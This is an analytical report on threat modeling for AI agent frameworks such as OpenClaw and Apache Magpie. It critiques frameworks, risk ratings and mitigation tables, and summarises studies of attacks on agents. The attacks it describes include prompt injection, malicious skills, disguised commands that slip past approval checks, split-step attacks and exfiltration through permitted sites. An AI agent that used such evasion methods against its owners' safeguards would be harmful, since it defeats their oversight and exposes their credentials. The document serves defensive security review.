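In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how much different security frameworks cover. They first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model go through it, propose threats, and explain how each one differed from known risks to a single AI model without memory.

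This produced about 1,700 candidates. A specialist with a professional certificate in agentic AI from NVIDIA reviewed them, and the team removed or revised those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

The team scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 meant minimal guidance, a 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the number of items on which it scored at least 2, divided by 193.

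| Framework | Coverage | Items with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% (126 items) | 28 |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% (120 items) | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 62.2% (120 items) | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% (102 items) | 19 |

OWASP's lead over ATLAS is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison was uneven. Nguyen and colleagues scored five OWASP documents together, including a guide to threat modeling with MAESTRO and advice on security controls, so the 65.3% applies to the whole set rather than to the Top 10 alone.

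The scores are for the spring 2025 version of ATLAS, which had 14 tactics and predated most of MITRE's techniques for agents. The scale also favours advice on defence, which is a smaller part of ATLAS.

The choice of items affects the totals too. Only seven of the 193 are about injection, so a framework could omit the subject and lose less than four percentage points. Non-determinism, a model's tendency to behave differently from one run to the next, has 34 items. Several items matter only to systems that use particular planning algorithms. Of the five items that no framework covered, one is called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which is too vague to cover.

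The paper also contradicts itself. Its abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least that share of one category. The text puts OWASP first in five categories, but the table puts it first in four, one of them a three-way tie. The team describes one expert reviewer for the threat list and reports no measure of agreement between the scorers.

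A 12.5-point gap measured in this way is not a good reason to choose OWASP over ATLAS. STRIDE wasn't one of the 16 frameworks studied, so the results don't help in deciding whether to use it either. The low number of top scores is more informative. Even OWASP, which did best, had a direct and specific mitigation in its five documents for only 28 of the 193 items, so a maintainer who adopts a framework still has to work out most of the defences.

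### Do several schemes find more than one?

The best case for a second scheme comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Google protocol that lets agents make payments. The researchers first listed 48 threats using MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol.

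STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat scenarios, which matched 32 of the 48 threats on the list, 19 fully and 13 in part, and added no new ones. Two outside specialists examined the 16 unmatched threats and judged them all valid and distinct. On these numbers, a team that relied on STRIDE alone would have missed a third of the list.

But the comparison was between a detailed analysis by researchers and single runs of a program, and further runs might have found more threats. The categories also don't seem to have been the only problem, since STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven threats to accountability even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. Using a second scheme may therefore reveal some threats just because it involves more time spent looking.

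Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues show the diminishing returns more clearly. They compared the results of their three methods with OWASP's LLM list. Nine of the list's ten risks applied to the company's system. The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine, and the other two methods each covered the same four, so the third method added no new kind of risk. All three missed supply-chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

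The researchers found those five gaps by comparing against the OWASP list. Reading its ten headings revealed more than doing a third full analysis did. The study covers only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which risks, but the result is consistent with the schemes being different in kind. A short list of subjects is an easy way to check a method that generates threats, while a second method that generates threats may repeat the first one's omissions.

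Permanent labels take much more work than a check. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 OWASP agentic codes to the 451 records in their collection that fell within the list's scope. That is an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 records had more than one. To keep the labels consistent, they wrote a rule for each code and stored a reason for every match. They also warn against treating the counts as a ranking of risks, because the codes overlap.

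At the same rate, OpenClaw's 22 threats would need about 47 OWASP codes in addition to their existing ATLAS matches. Rechecking just the ATLAS matches at every monthly release would require 264 checks a year. Assigning the codes and rechecking the matches would not add any threats or mitigations to the registry.

The labels are worth this effort only if someone uses them, such as a company that searches many registries for one technique. Otherwise a project can go through a scheme once, write down any new threats in plain words and leave out the codes.

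### Which scheme to use

**A small volunteer project** should diagram the feature, apply STRIDE to it, and ask whose text can reach the model and whose powers the model then uses. It should then read the ten OWASP headings. For the web-fetch feature, these steps identify all nine rows of the table without ATLAS. The project doesn't need to maintain any catalog numbers.

A template with these steps would make the work easier to repeat. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven of the company's developers, who asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticket system.

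**A large framework** such as OpenClaw has more reason to maintain ATLAS matches, because other organisations depend on the software and may want to look up known attacks on it. One person should be responsible for keeping the matches current. If nobody will do this, the maintainers should leave the ATLAS identifiers out. The maintainers should also review MAESTRO's deployment and monitoring layers whenever the default installation changes.

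**A reviewer of someone else's model** should choose a different scheme, because the same one is likely to lead to the same omissions. OpenClaw's maintainers organised their registry by ATLAS tactics. A reviewer using STRIDE would soon reach repudiation and check whether the agent's transcripts show which actions came from the owner and which from a web page. Magpie's maintainers used STRIDE for their security skills, so the OWASP list and the ATLAS case studies are more likely to reveal something new there. Whatever the scheme, the reviewer should also trace at least one piece of outside text through the whole system, since Huang found threats in all seven layers of OpenClaw but still left out the fetched page.

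## Writing, rating and reviewing an entry

OpenClaw's maintainers describe each threat in the same eight fields and give most threats a risk rating. Readers can check much of the content of these fields, but the ratings are less reliable because the maintainers apply their own rating rule inconsistently and give no evidence for one of its two inputs.

### One entry, field by field

T-EXEC-004, "Exec approval bypass", is about commands that slip past the owner's approval. An owner can set OpenClaw to run only the commands on a permitted list and to ask about the rest, and an attacker may try to disguise a forbidden command as a permitted one. Besides a one-line description, OpenClaw's entry had this content in September 2026:

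| Field | Content | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | T-EXEC-004 | See whether the number still leads to the same threat |
| ATLAS technique | Craft Adversarial Data | Compare the threat with MITRE's definition |
| Attack vector | Disguised commands, aliases, altered file paths | Test whether the approval check catches each kind |
| Affected components | The approval code, by file name, and the permitted list | Read those files |
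| Current mitigations | The permitted list, questions to the owner, and rewriting each command in a standard form before comparing it with the list | Look for each measure in the code and the default settings |
| Residual risk | High, because the rewriting catches some disguises but not all | Look for a disguise that still works |
| Recommendations | Keep extending the rewriting to new disguises | No clear test |

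An identifier is only useful if it's permanent. When OpenClaw's maintainers split the registry into one page per ATLAS tactic, they kept the old links working, so readers of an article that cites T-EXEC-004 can still reach the right entry. That entry's match to ATLAS is weaker, because MITRE's technique covers input that misleads a model, while this attack misleads an ordinary filter.

The file names are the most useful detail, because a reviewer can use them to find the relevant code. The neighbouring entry on tool arguments gives only "All tool invocations", which could mean almost any part of the program.

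Mitigations are easiest to check when they include a number. In February 2026, OpenClaw's entry on intercepted pairing codes said the codes expired after 30 seconds. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the registry as it stood in May, gives one hour for chat contacts and five minutes for other machines. Anyone could have checked either version against the source code. The residual risk stayed at Medium even though the new figures give an attacker up to 120 times as long to use a stolen code, so the maintainers evidently hadn't based the rating on how long the codes last.

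A mitigation also needs a note on whether it is on by default. T-EXEC-004 doesn't mention that OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval by default, so the allowlist and approval prompts in the entry protect only owners who have turned them on.

The reason for a residual risk rating is more useful than the level because readers can test the reason. In February, the maintainers rated tampering with configuration Medium because it "Requires local access". But three days before the date on that version of the threat model, a researcher had shown that a web page could change OpenClaw's settings, so the reason was wrong for any owner who hadn't updated.

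A recommendation is checkable if it describes work that can be finished. In February the maintainers recommended that OpenClaw start rewriting commands in a standard form, and by September the measure was listed as a mitigation. The recommendation that replaced it, to keep extending the rewriting, has no end point. OpenClaw gives contributors better advice, which is to make proposals as specific as a limit of 10 messages per minute from each sender.

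The format has no field for who rated the threat, when, on what evidence or for which version of the software. Apache Magpie's maintainers at least tie their whole threat model to one exact state of the code, so readers know which code to compare it with.

### How OpenClaw rates a threat

OpenClaw's maintainers rate a threat by its likelihood and impact. They define four risk levels, each with a general description. They also give a combination of likelihood and impact for three of the levels.

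| Risk level | General description | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Full system compromise | High likelihood and critical impact |
| High | Significant damage likely | Medium likelihood and critical impact |
| Medium | Moderate risk | Low likelihood and high impact |
| Low | Unlikely and limited impact | None given |

A threat's level determines its priority. Critical threats are P0 (immediate work), High threats are P1 (short term), and Medium threats are P2. OpenClaw's matrix applies this to 13 of the 22 threats.

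| Likelihood | Impact | Threats | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Critical | Direct prompt injection; malicious skills | Critical |
| Medium | Critical | Credential harvesting by a skill (T-EXFIL-003) | Critical |
| Medium | Critical | Unauthorized command execution (T-IMPACT-001) | High |
| High | High | Indirect prompt injection | High |
| Medium | High | Approval bypass; token theft; data theft through web requests | High |
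| High | Medium | Resource exhaustion (T-IMPACT-002) | High |
| High | Medium | Evading the marketplace scanner (T-EVADE-001) | Medium |
| Low | High | Pairing-code interception; sender spoofing; poisoned skill updates | Medium |

Credential harvesting and unauthorized command execution have the same likelihood and impact but are rated at different levels. Applying the definitions as written would roughly swap the two ratings. Medium likelihood and critical impact should give High, so credential harvesting is rated one level too high. But an attacker who can run any command on the owner's computer is close to "full system compromise", which is Critical whatever the likelihood.

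The lower rating may have practical effects. In the May version, the entry on command execution recommends running commands in a sandbox by default. This would also have removed one of OpenClaw's best-known weaknesses, but none of the numbered recommendations in the registry's summary addresses that threat.

Resource exhaustion and scanner evasion also have different levels despite sharing the same combination, high likelihood and medium impact. The definitions don't cover that combination, so there is no way to tell from them which level is right. Six of the 13 rated threats have combinations that the definitions leave out.

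The matrix also disagrees with the entries. In the May version, OpenClaw rated three threats higher under residual risk than in the matrix:

- Command execution was Critical in its entry and High in the matrix.
- Scanner evasion was High in its entry and Medium in the matrix.
- Poisoned skill updates were High in their entry and Medium in the matrix.

If the matrix shows the risk before mitigations, these figures are impossible, because a mitigation can't leave more risk than there was at the start. If it shows the risk after mitigations, the two ratings should match. The maintainers don't say which they meant.

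### The nine threats without a rating

Nine threats don't appear in the matrix at all:

- discovery of exposed gateways
- probing of messaging channels
- tool argument injection
- configuration tampering
- escape from the markers around fetched content
- tool enumeration
- extraction of session data
- unauthorized message sending
- reputation damage

The threats left out of the matrix aren't simply the least serious. The entry for one of them, tool argument injection, gives a residual risk of High. Six of the others were rated Medium in May, the same rating as four threats in the matrix. Exposed gateways and altered settings were central to two of the four attacks that MITRE wrote up, but a reader who used the matrix as a list of priorities would miss both.

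Configuration tampering has a recommendation in the medium-term group, which suggests a P2 rating, so the maintainers may have judged its priority without recording it. Until they add the nine missing rows, readers can't tell which threats the maintainers considered minor and which they forgot to rate.

### A rule that would repair the matrix

The maintainers could remove the contradictions by always giving the same combination the same level. One way is to let L be 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high likelihood, and I be 1, 2, 3 or 4 for low, medium, high or critical impact. The score is L × I, and the levels are:

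- Critical for 10 or more
- High for 6 to 9
- Medium for 3 to 5
- Low for 1 or 2

This rule matches all three combinations in OpenClaw's definitions and 11 of the 13 ratings in its matrix. The other two ratings become High under the rule. Credential harvesting scores 2 × 4 = 8 and drops to the same level as command execution, while scanner evasion scores 3 × 2 = 6 and rises to the same level as resource exhaustion.

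The numbers are only ranks, so a score of 12 doesn't mean twice the danger of a 6. A table of the 12 possible combinations would work just as well, and a short script could then reject any rating that didn't match it. The maintainers would also have to drop "full system compromise" as a separate route to Critical, or mark it as an exception. Otherwise two people could follow the definitions correctly and still reach different ratings.

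### Why a rule can't fix a guessed likelihood

A consistent rule can still give the wrong rating if its inputs are wrong. Under the rule above, moving the likelihood one step up or down could change the level of 12 of the 13 threats, all except indirect prompt injection. A maintainer who is unsure whether a threat's likelihood is medium or high is therefore often unsure of its priority too.

OpenClaw's maintainers don't define "likelihood", so it isn't clear what they are estimating. For a malicious skill, it could reasonably mean the chance that someone will publish one or the chance that a particular owner will install one this year. Publication is certain, because attackers have already published hundreds. Installation is much less likely and depends on how the owner chooses skills, so it calls for a different rating.

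A further problem with prompt injection is that its success depends on the model. The success rates that OpenClaw cites for two models differ by a factor of 17. By September the maintainers had replaced the residual-risk level for direct prompt injection with "Model-tier dependent" and separate estimates for ordinary attacks and for attackers who adapt to a defence. This is more informative than a single level, but the matrix still lists one likelihood for all users.

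Outside reviewers don't resolve the uncertainty about severity. In his analysis for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang gave a Critical rating to the exposure of model-provider keys in OpenClaw's configuration. OpenClaw's maintainers gave a High rating to the theft of authentication tokens from configuration files. These are different secrets, so both ratings could be right, but neither side gives the evidence a reader would need to compare them.

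The maintainers could make likelihood ratings checkable by basing them on evidence about their own software. A method could get the highest grade if attackers have used it against OpenClaw's users, the middle grade if researchers have made it work on OpenClaw, and the lowest if neither has happened. Readers could then ask for the incident or demonstration behind a rating. The ratings would still not predict the next attack, because a method that nobody has tried may be easy to carry out.

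### What happens to a proposed entry

Contributors to OpenClaw only need to describe a threat in plain words. They may also list the affected components, estimate the severity and link to research. The maintainers promise a first look within 48 hours. They then assess the proposal, assign its identifier, ATLAS match and risk level, complete the remaining fields and add the entry to the registry.

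People can also propose a mitigation or describe how several threats combine, and they can correct an error without asking first. The promise covers only the initial triage, so a proposal could receive that on time and still wait indefinitely for a decision.

OpenClaw's June version of the rules also warned that the process is not for reporting live vulnerabilities, which go through a private channel. This is sensible because a public description of an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but newcomers may find the distinction hard to apply.

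### Have outsiders added anything?

There is little sign that outsiders have shaped the registry. On 8 February 2026, a single change added the registry, already complete, and the contribution rules to OpenClaw's *docs* folder. The change's listed co-author was Jamieson O'Reilly, who is responsible for the project's security and trust work. OpenClaw introduces him as the founder of the security company Dvuln, with experience in testing systems by attacking them.

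Over the next five weeks, people changed only a link and the page header, according to the file's line-by-line history. In late November, the registry still had the same 22 threats and 13 ratings and was still marked "1.0-draft". The maintainers promise to name contributors in the registry's acknowledgments, but the registry has no acknowledgments section. Outsiders may have corrected details without credit, but none has added a threat that is still in the registry.

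At least one contributor, thebenignhacker, has proposed new entries. *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit* lists eight threats and three attack chains, written up after an examination of OpenClaw's code. The maintainers had already accepted all six fixes that came from the same research. On 9 April the proposal was still open, with no visible reply from a maintainer. The only response was from another user, who suggested an outside service for checking an agent's actions. None of the eight threats' identifiers is in the current registry.

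The maintainers had reasons to refuse parts of the proposal. Most of the eight proposed entries describe particular flaws, such as a file of credentials that any user of the computer could read, and these belong in an advisory. The one on missing rate limits largely repeats T-IMPACT-002. The contributor also described two unfixed problems in public. But a short reply could have explained this. Without one, the contributor doesn't know whether to rewrite the proposal or give up.

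The proposal may also have gone to a repository that the maintainers stopped watching. OpenClaw (2026) created a separate repository for its threat data on 6 February, and until at least June the rules required proposals to go there. Under the current rules, proposals go to the main project as documentation issues. The proposal was number 7, which suggests that it went to the separate repository, since changes to the main code had already passed number 10,000.

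One unanswered proposal doesn't show how often the maintainers miss the 48-hour deadline, and someone may have read it without replying. The maintainers could show that they meet the deadline by publishing the dates of each proposal, its first response and the decision.

### Why most open-source developers work without a registry

OpenClaw is unusual in having a written registry. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers, who had an average of almost 13 years' experience, for *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical, and also very hard*. The researchers favoured security-related projects and excluded people who never considered threats, so typical projects probably do less threat modeling than those in the study.

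The paper gives ranges instead of exact counts. "Almost all" participants (22 to 24) worked ad hoc, considering threats when something seemed risky rather than at a fixed stage. Some kept imagining attacks as they wrote code, and some relied on threats they already knew. Others started with standard protections, and a few of those never asked which threats the protections were for. Only a few participants (one to four) routinely used a structured method. One used STRIDE, and another used attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it.

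About half the participants shared threats mainly through issue trackers. This gives each threat its own discussion, but nobody can see all the threats together. A registry solves this problem, so it matters why the developers didn't keep one.

Time was one reason. Volunteers preferred building features, some feared that formal procedures would drive other volunteers away, and a few expected any document to go out of date as the code changed. OpenClaw's rules save contributors time by accepting a plain description, but the maintainers then have to do the rest. By 26 August the project had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or copies made by other developers. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers discuss coping with a surge of proposed changes, which compete with threat entries for their attention.

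Participants also lacked expertise, and only company-backed projects relied on security specialists. Some doubted that a structured method would help without a specialist. One developer had seen people use frameworks to "fool themselves into thinking they're secure because they checked off all the boxes". OpenClaw had O'Reilly's expertise when it wrote the registry, which may be why the first version was so complete. The matrix still had errors, so even an expert's document needs a second reader.

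Decentralization makes a second reader harder to find. Contributors come and go, and add features that the original threat model did not cover. One participant recalled a colleague who listed threats and mitigations largely alone, for a team that later disappeared. Projects without a clear hierarchy can also struggle to agree on whether a threat is real. Another participant said that such decisions take a long time, "especially if the answer is no". This could explain a proposal left open for weeks.

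### What Kaur and colleagues recommend

Kaur and colleagues advise designers to make threat-modeling methods quick and flexible, and to provide templates and simple examples. They also want tools that work inside GitHub and record what a project's developers know but haven't written down.

Their most practical suggestion comes from a company-backed project where a security team built the full threat model and turned it into a checklist. Other developers use the checklist to review code without having to know the model. OpenClaw could do the same with its registry. For example, a developer who changes the approval code could get a short list of questions drawn from T-EXEC-004.

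Kaur and colleagues counted known vulnerabilities in 32 of the participants' projects and found no clear relationship with how the developers worked. The three projects with more structured processes had 0, 2 and 95 known vulnerabilities. Most of the ad hoc projects had none or one, though some had more than 30. The projects differed too much in size and purpose for the comparison to show whether structured work makes software safer, and the researchers call for a proper study.

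They also recommend starting with projects that have many forks, because a fork can inherit the original's threat model. OpenClaw is an obvious candidate, even if many of its 81,000 forks are only working copies. But a fork can also inherit the threat model's mistakes. One participant assumed that an inherited threat model was sound, while another reviewed it and added threats. Anyone who adopts OpenClaw's registry without such a review also adopts its contradictory ratings and its nine unrated threats.

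## Linking mitigations to threats and checking that they work

A registry describes what can go wrong, but owners' safety depends on the mitigations listed beside each threat. As in ATLAS, one mitigation can address several threats and vice versa, so a table links them, with threats in rows, mitigations in columns and a mark wherever a mitigation should help. However, a mark can stand for anything from an untested idea to a defense that has withstood attacks.

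### Reading a table of threats and mitigations

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers open-source software that checks an agent's actions against rules before they run. It includes a table that sets six threats against the toolkit's four main parts, with mitigations listed in 23 of the 24 cells. For prompt injection, one cell lists checks and approvals before an action, and another lists replay and signs of unusual behaviour. The checks and approvals could prevent harm, while replay mainly helps people understand an attack afterward, and someone who only counted filled cells would miss this difference.

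The columns also show how much depends on a single measure. In the STRIDE appendix of Apache Magpie, the filter for untrusted text appears in five rows across four of the six skill families. The maintainers haven't finished connecting that filter to the skills, so the protection in all five rows is weaker than it looks.

All 33 rows in the appendix list at least one mitigation. But the mitigation for a flood of bogus reports is to leave rate limits to whoever runs the mailing list, and the mitigation for a public patch that reveals the flaw it fixes is to release quickly and accept the remaining risk. The maintainers state both openly, but reporting "33 of 33 threats mitigated" would count both as working controls.

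### Four states of a mitigation

A registry can avoid this by recording which of four states apply to each mitigation:

- **Proposed:** someone has recommended it, but no user has it yet.
- **Built:** the code exists, though owners may have to turn it on.
- **On by default:** it works in a new installation without any action by the owner.
- **Tested against an attacker:** someone who knew how it works tried to defeat it and published how often they succeeded.

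A project can test a sandbox thoroughly and still ship it switched off, so a tested mitigation isn't necessarily on by default. Ordinary software tests don't count as attacker tests, because they check the cases the developers thought of.

Suppose a small agent framework has a registry with six threats and five mitigations. "Optional" means built but off by default.

| Threat | Sender allowlist | Content markers | Skill scanner | Sandbox | Token encryption |
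|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger messages the agent | Default, tested | | | | |
| A web page plants an instruction | | Default | | Optional, tested | |
| A skill contains malware | | | Default, tested | Optional | |
| The agent runs a harmful command | | | | Optional, tested | |
| A thief copies stored tokens | | | | | Proposed |
| False information enters memory | | Default | | | |

For any state s, the coverage is the number of threats with at least one mitigation in that state, divided by the number of threats:

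coverage(s) = |{t : some mitigation for t is in state s}| / |T|

| What the registry counts | Threats | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any mitigation listed | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Built | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| On by default | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| The same mitigation is on by default and tested | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The web-page threat has one mitigation that is on by default and a different one that has been tested, but none that is both, so it should not be counted in the last line. Test results should go in the cell for each threat and mitigation, not in the column heading, because the sandbox has been tested against harmful commands but not against malicious skills. Each cell should also include the result, because otherwise a scanner that catches half of all malware would look the same as one that catches nearly all of it.

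### OpenClaw's recommendations

The registry of OpenClaw has a summary of recommendations with numbers up to R-010. In late November 2026 they were in these states:

| Number | What it would add | State |
|---|---|---|
| R-001 | No longer listed | Unknown |
| R-002 | A sandbox for skills | Proposed |
| R-003 | Checks on output before sensitive actions | Proposed |
| R-004 | A rate limit for each sender | Proposed |
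| R-005 | Encryption of stored tokens | Proposed |
| R-006 | Better approval prompts and recognition of disguised commands | Partly built |
| R-007 | A list of permitted sites for web requests | Proposed |
| R-008 | Grades for how reliably a sender's identity has been checked | Built in the core, not yet adopted by every channel |
| R-009 | Checks that nobody has altered the configuration | Proposed |
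| R-010 | Signed updates and fixed versions for skills | Proposed |

Seven of the nine remaining recommendations are only proposals, and the maintainers record no attacker test for the other two. Unfinished work is normal in a list of recommendations. But the nine address only 11 of the 22 threats, so readers can't use the list to follow the project's progress on the other 11.

R-001 has disappeared, and the maintainers don't record whether they finished it or dropped it. They mark R-008 "Implemented in core", but an owner who uses Telegram can't tell from this whether Telegram messages benefit.

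### What the marketplace ratings rest on

OpenClaw also rates the effectiveness of nine controls on ClawHub.

| Control | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning of file paths | High | Stops files from landing outside their folder |
| 50 MB size limit | High | Prevents resource exhaustion |
| VirusTotal scan | High when enabled | Detection by antivirus engines |
| Pattern scan | Medium-High | Covers many known kinds of abuse |
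| Language-model review | Medium-High | Catches behaviour that patterns miss |
| Minimum account age | Medium | Raises the bar for new attackers |
| File-type check | Medium | Only text files scanned, still exploitable |
| Moderation status | Medium | Manual review possible |
| Required instruction file | Low | Informational only |

These ratings measure effectiveness against different threats. The size limit may well deserve "High" for stopping oversized uploads, but it does nothing about a small malicious skill. If the maintainers rated each control against each threat, the first two rows would be blank for malicious skills, and readers would see that protection against them depends mostly on scanning and review.

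The reasons given for those controls describe how a tool works, not how much it catches. Two 2026 studies provide some of the missing evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. The scanners were VirusTotal, the pattern scan and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. The research team came from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so people close to the project have published measurements, but the registry doesn't use them.

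The three scanners rarely agreed. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills, and all three flagged only 0.69% of the collection. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector also flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills judged merely suspicious. The scanners detect different dangers, which is another reason to rate them separately for each threat. But ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's 150 out of 206 isn't an independent detection rate.

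In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used human judgment instead. Two annotators reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, discussed their disagreements and decided that 69 deserved a flag. The scanners' detection rates, weighted to represent the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came, ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%.

Their standard was broad, since a flag meant that a skill needed human review, not that it was malicious. An antivirus engine can't be expected to find every such skill. The pool also included only skills whose latest version matched an archive from March, so the rates don't describe the whole marketplace. The registry leaves it uncertain whether ClawHub's operators have enabled the optional scans. Xiong and Zhang help clarify this, as they found that about 95% of listings had usable results from all three scanners in June.

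Both studies examined skills that people had already uploaded. Neither had an attacker rewrite a skill until it passed the scanner, so the ratings are not yet based on the most important test for a scanner.

### Magpie's claims and disclaimers

Apache Magpie's maintainers list 36 properties the software should have rather than grading their controls. For each property, they give any conditions, a sign of a violation, and a severity.

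| Claimed property | Condition | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read credential files | Secure setup in use | The agent or a sandboxed command can read a credential |
| Every change waits for the operator's approval | Approval prompts on | A change happens without a prompt |
| The container gateway refuses containers with special privileges | Gateway in use | Such a container starts |

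Testers know what would disprove each of these claims, which they can't learn from a rating of "Medium-High". The conditions also show when a protection depends on the operator's settings. According to one claim, if the check on shell commands has an internal error, it lets the command through, while the check on which models may see private text blocks the text if it fails.

The maintainers also separate proposed mitigations from claims about existing ones. They want any tool that applies an emailed patch to confirm that a person reviewed that exact patch. No such tool exists yet, so they record this check as an unmet design requirement for Magpie.

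The method is weaker on the fourth state. For 27 of the claims, the source is "documented", which means a maintainer wrote the property down in a project file. This is evidence that the maintainer committed to the property, but it doesn't show that anyone tested it. The maintainers plan a quarterly exercise in which people attack the security skills, but the threat model still lists it as unscheduled.

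Magpie also has 17 disclaimers, each stating a protection that it does not provide. Many come with a "false friend", a feature that looks like the missing protection. Three examples show how this prevents false assurance.

The tool agent-guard inspects commands before they run, but according to its disclaimer, it does not flag or block a command that reads the operator's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the disclaimer, operators might infer from the tool's name that it contains the agent. Operators who know about this limit will rely on the sandbox to hide the keys.

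The network gateway limits which sites programs can contact, but it doesn't inspect what they send. If GitHub is on the permitted list, a manipulated agent could post a secret there. The operator therefore also has to restrict what the agent's GitHub credentials can do.

Magpie replaces personal details in reports with identifiers before the model sees them. The same detail always produces the same identifier, so someone with a list of likely names can compute the identifier for each and look for a match. Operators shouldn't treat the edited text as anonymous.

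### What stops a project from disclaiming too much

A disclaimer can also become an excuse. As Magpie's backtest showed, an overly broad one can close a valid report.

The maintainers now limit disclaimers in three ways. First, several disclaimers contain an explicit exception. For example, Magpie doesn't promise to stop a container from escaping to the host, but that disclaimer doesn't cover the filter that keeps one project away from another's containers. Second, a statement can close a report only if it appears in project documentation or a member of the management committee has confirmed it. Third, anyone who changes the threat model has to test the new version on every report that the project has fixed. If it would have closed any of them, someone has to narrow the change before it can go in.

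That last check works well against repeated mistakes but can't detect a bad disclaimer about something nobody has reported. Magpie disclaims protection against a prompt-injection attacker who knows that the project's files contain a secret. The disclaimer is honest, and operators can learn from it to keep secrets elsewhere, but the attack it excludes is close to the one many of them fear most. Disclaimed attacks are therefore part of the residual risk.

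### Attack tests of OpenClaw and its variants

Several research teams have measured how often attacks get through OpenClaw's defences. They used models from early 2026 or earlier, so the exact rates will have changed, but their comparisons still show which kinds of mitigation helped.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested human approval, which many registries list as a mitigation. It ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, first without and then with an added approval layer. The layer automatically allowed known safe commands, checked the rest for signs of danger, and blocked risky commands or held them for a person to approve.

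| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Extra attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

Without the layer, 156 attacks succeeded across the six models. The layer stopped 18 of them, or about 12%. It helped least where the model was weakest, probably because a person can reject only the commands that the software flags. The layer judged each command separately, so it could miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder were especially hard to stop, with an average defence rate of 17%, though only three scenarios tested this.

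Shan and colleagues leave tests with real human operators to future work, so their figures don't account for tired or hurried reviewers, who might approve an attack that the layer had caught.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 test cases against OpenClaw and five products built on or around it. Overall attack success ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw, with OpenClaw at 19.4%. The products didn't all use the same model, so these rates aren't a clean ranking. Many of the successful attacks were ordinary commands that an owner might have good reason to request, such as listing network connections.

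A more useful comparison tested the same model, Kimi K2.5, in two products. Attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, even though KimiClaw has a filter that rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, a protection that a registry could list. A mitigation tested in one product may therefore not work as well in another, even if both use the same model.

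### Which listed defences lowered the success rate

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a mitigation table cell by cell. They ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw and two hardened variants, NemoClaw and SeClaw, testing each system with five models. Each task ran in a copy of the real software that contained marked credentials. A program checked whether the marks appeared anywhere they shouldn't or whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

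SeClaw has eight of the eleven defences the researchers defined. They tested seven of these by comparing SeClaw with OpenClaw on the attacks each defence should stop.

| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it should stop | Fall in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of skill contents | Malicious plugins and scripts | 66 |
| Audit of skill privileges | Hidden instructions in skills | 28 |
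| Separation of tasks | Secrets passing between tasks or agents | 14 |
| Detection of leaks in output | Credentials leaving the system | 12 |
| Authorization of actions | Indirect prompt injection | 9 |
| Guard model that screens input | Some indirect prompt injection | 6 |
| Memory integrity checks | Poisoned memory | 1 |

All seven would get the same mark in an ordinary table. The biggest fall came mostly from removing a feature, not from the audit. SeClaw doesn't load plugins that come with skills, so attacks through those plugins never succeeded, while in OpenClaw and NemoClaw they succeeded every time with every model. The drawback is that SeClaw's users can't use those plugins. Niu and colleagues conclude, "Theoretical defense coverage does not predict empirical impact."

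The averages combine models with different results. SeClaw reduced overall attack success against GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, indirect prompt injection succeeded 71% of the time in SeClaw, compared with 58% in OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues trace such reversals to SeClaw's structured tool calls, in which some models filled a required field with a real credential. They compared whole platforms and didn't switch off one defence at a time, so other differences between the platforms may have contributed to each fall in attack success.

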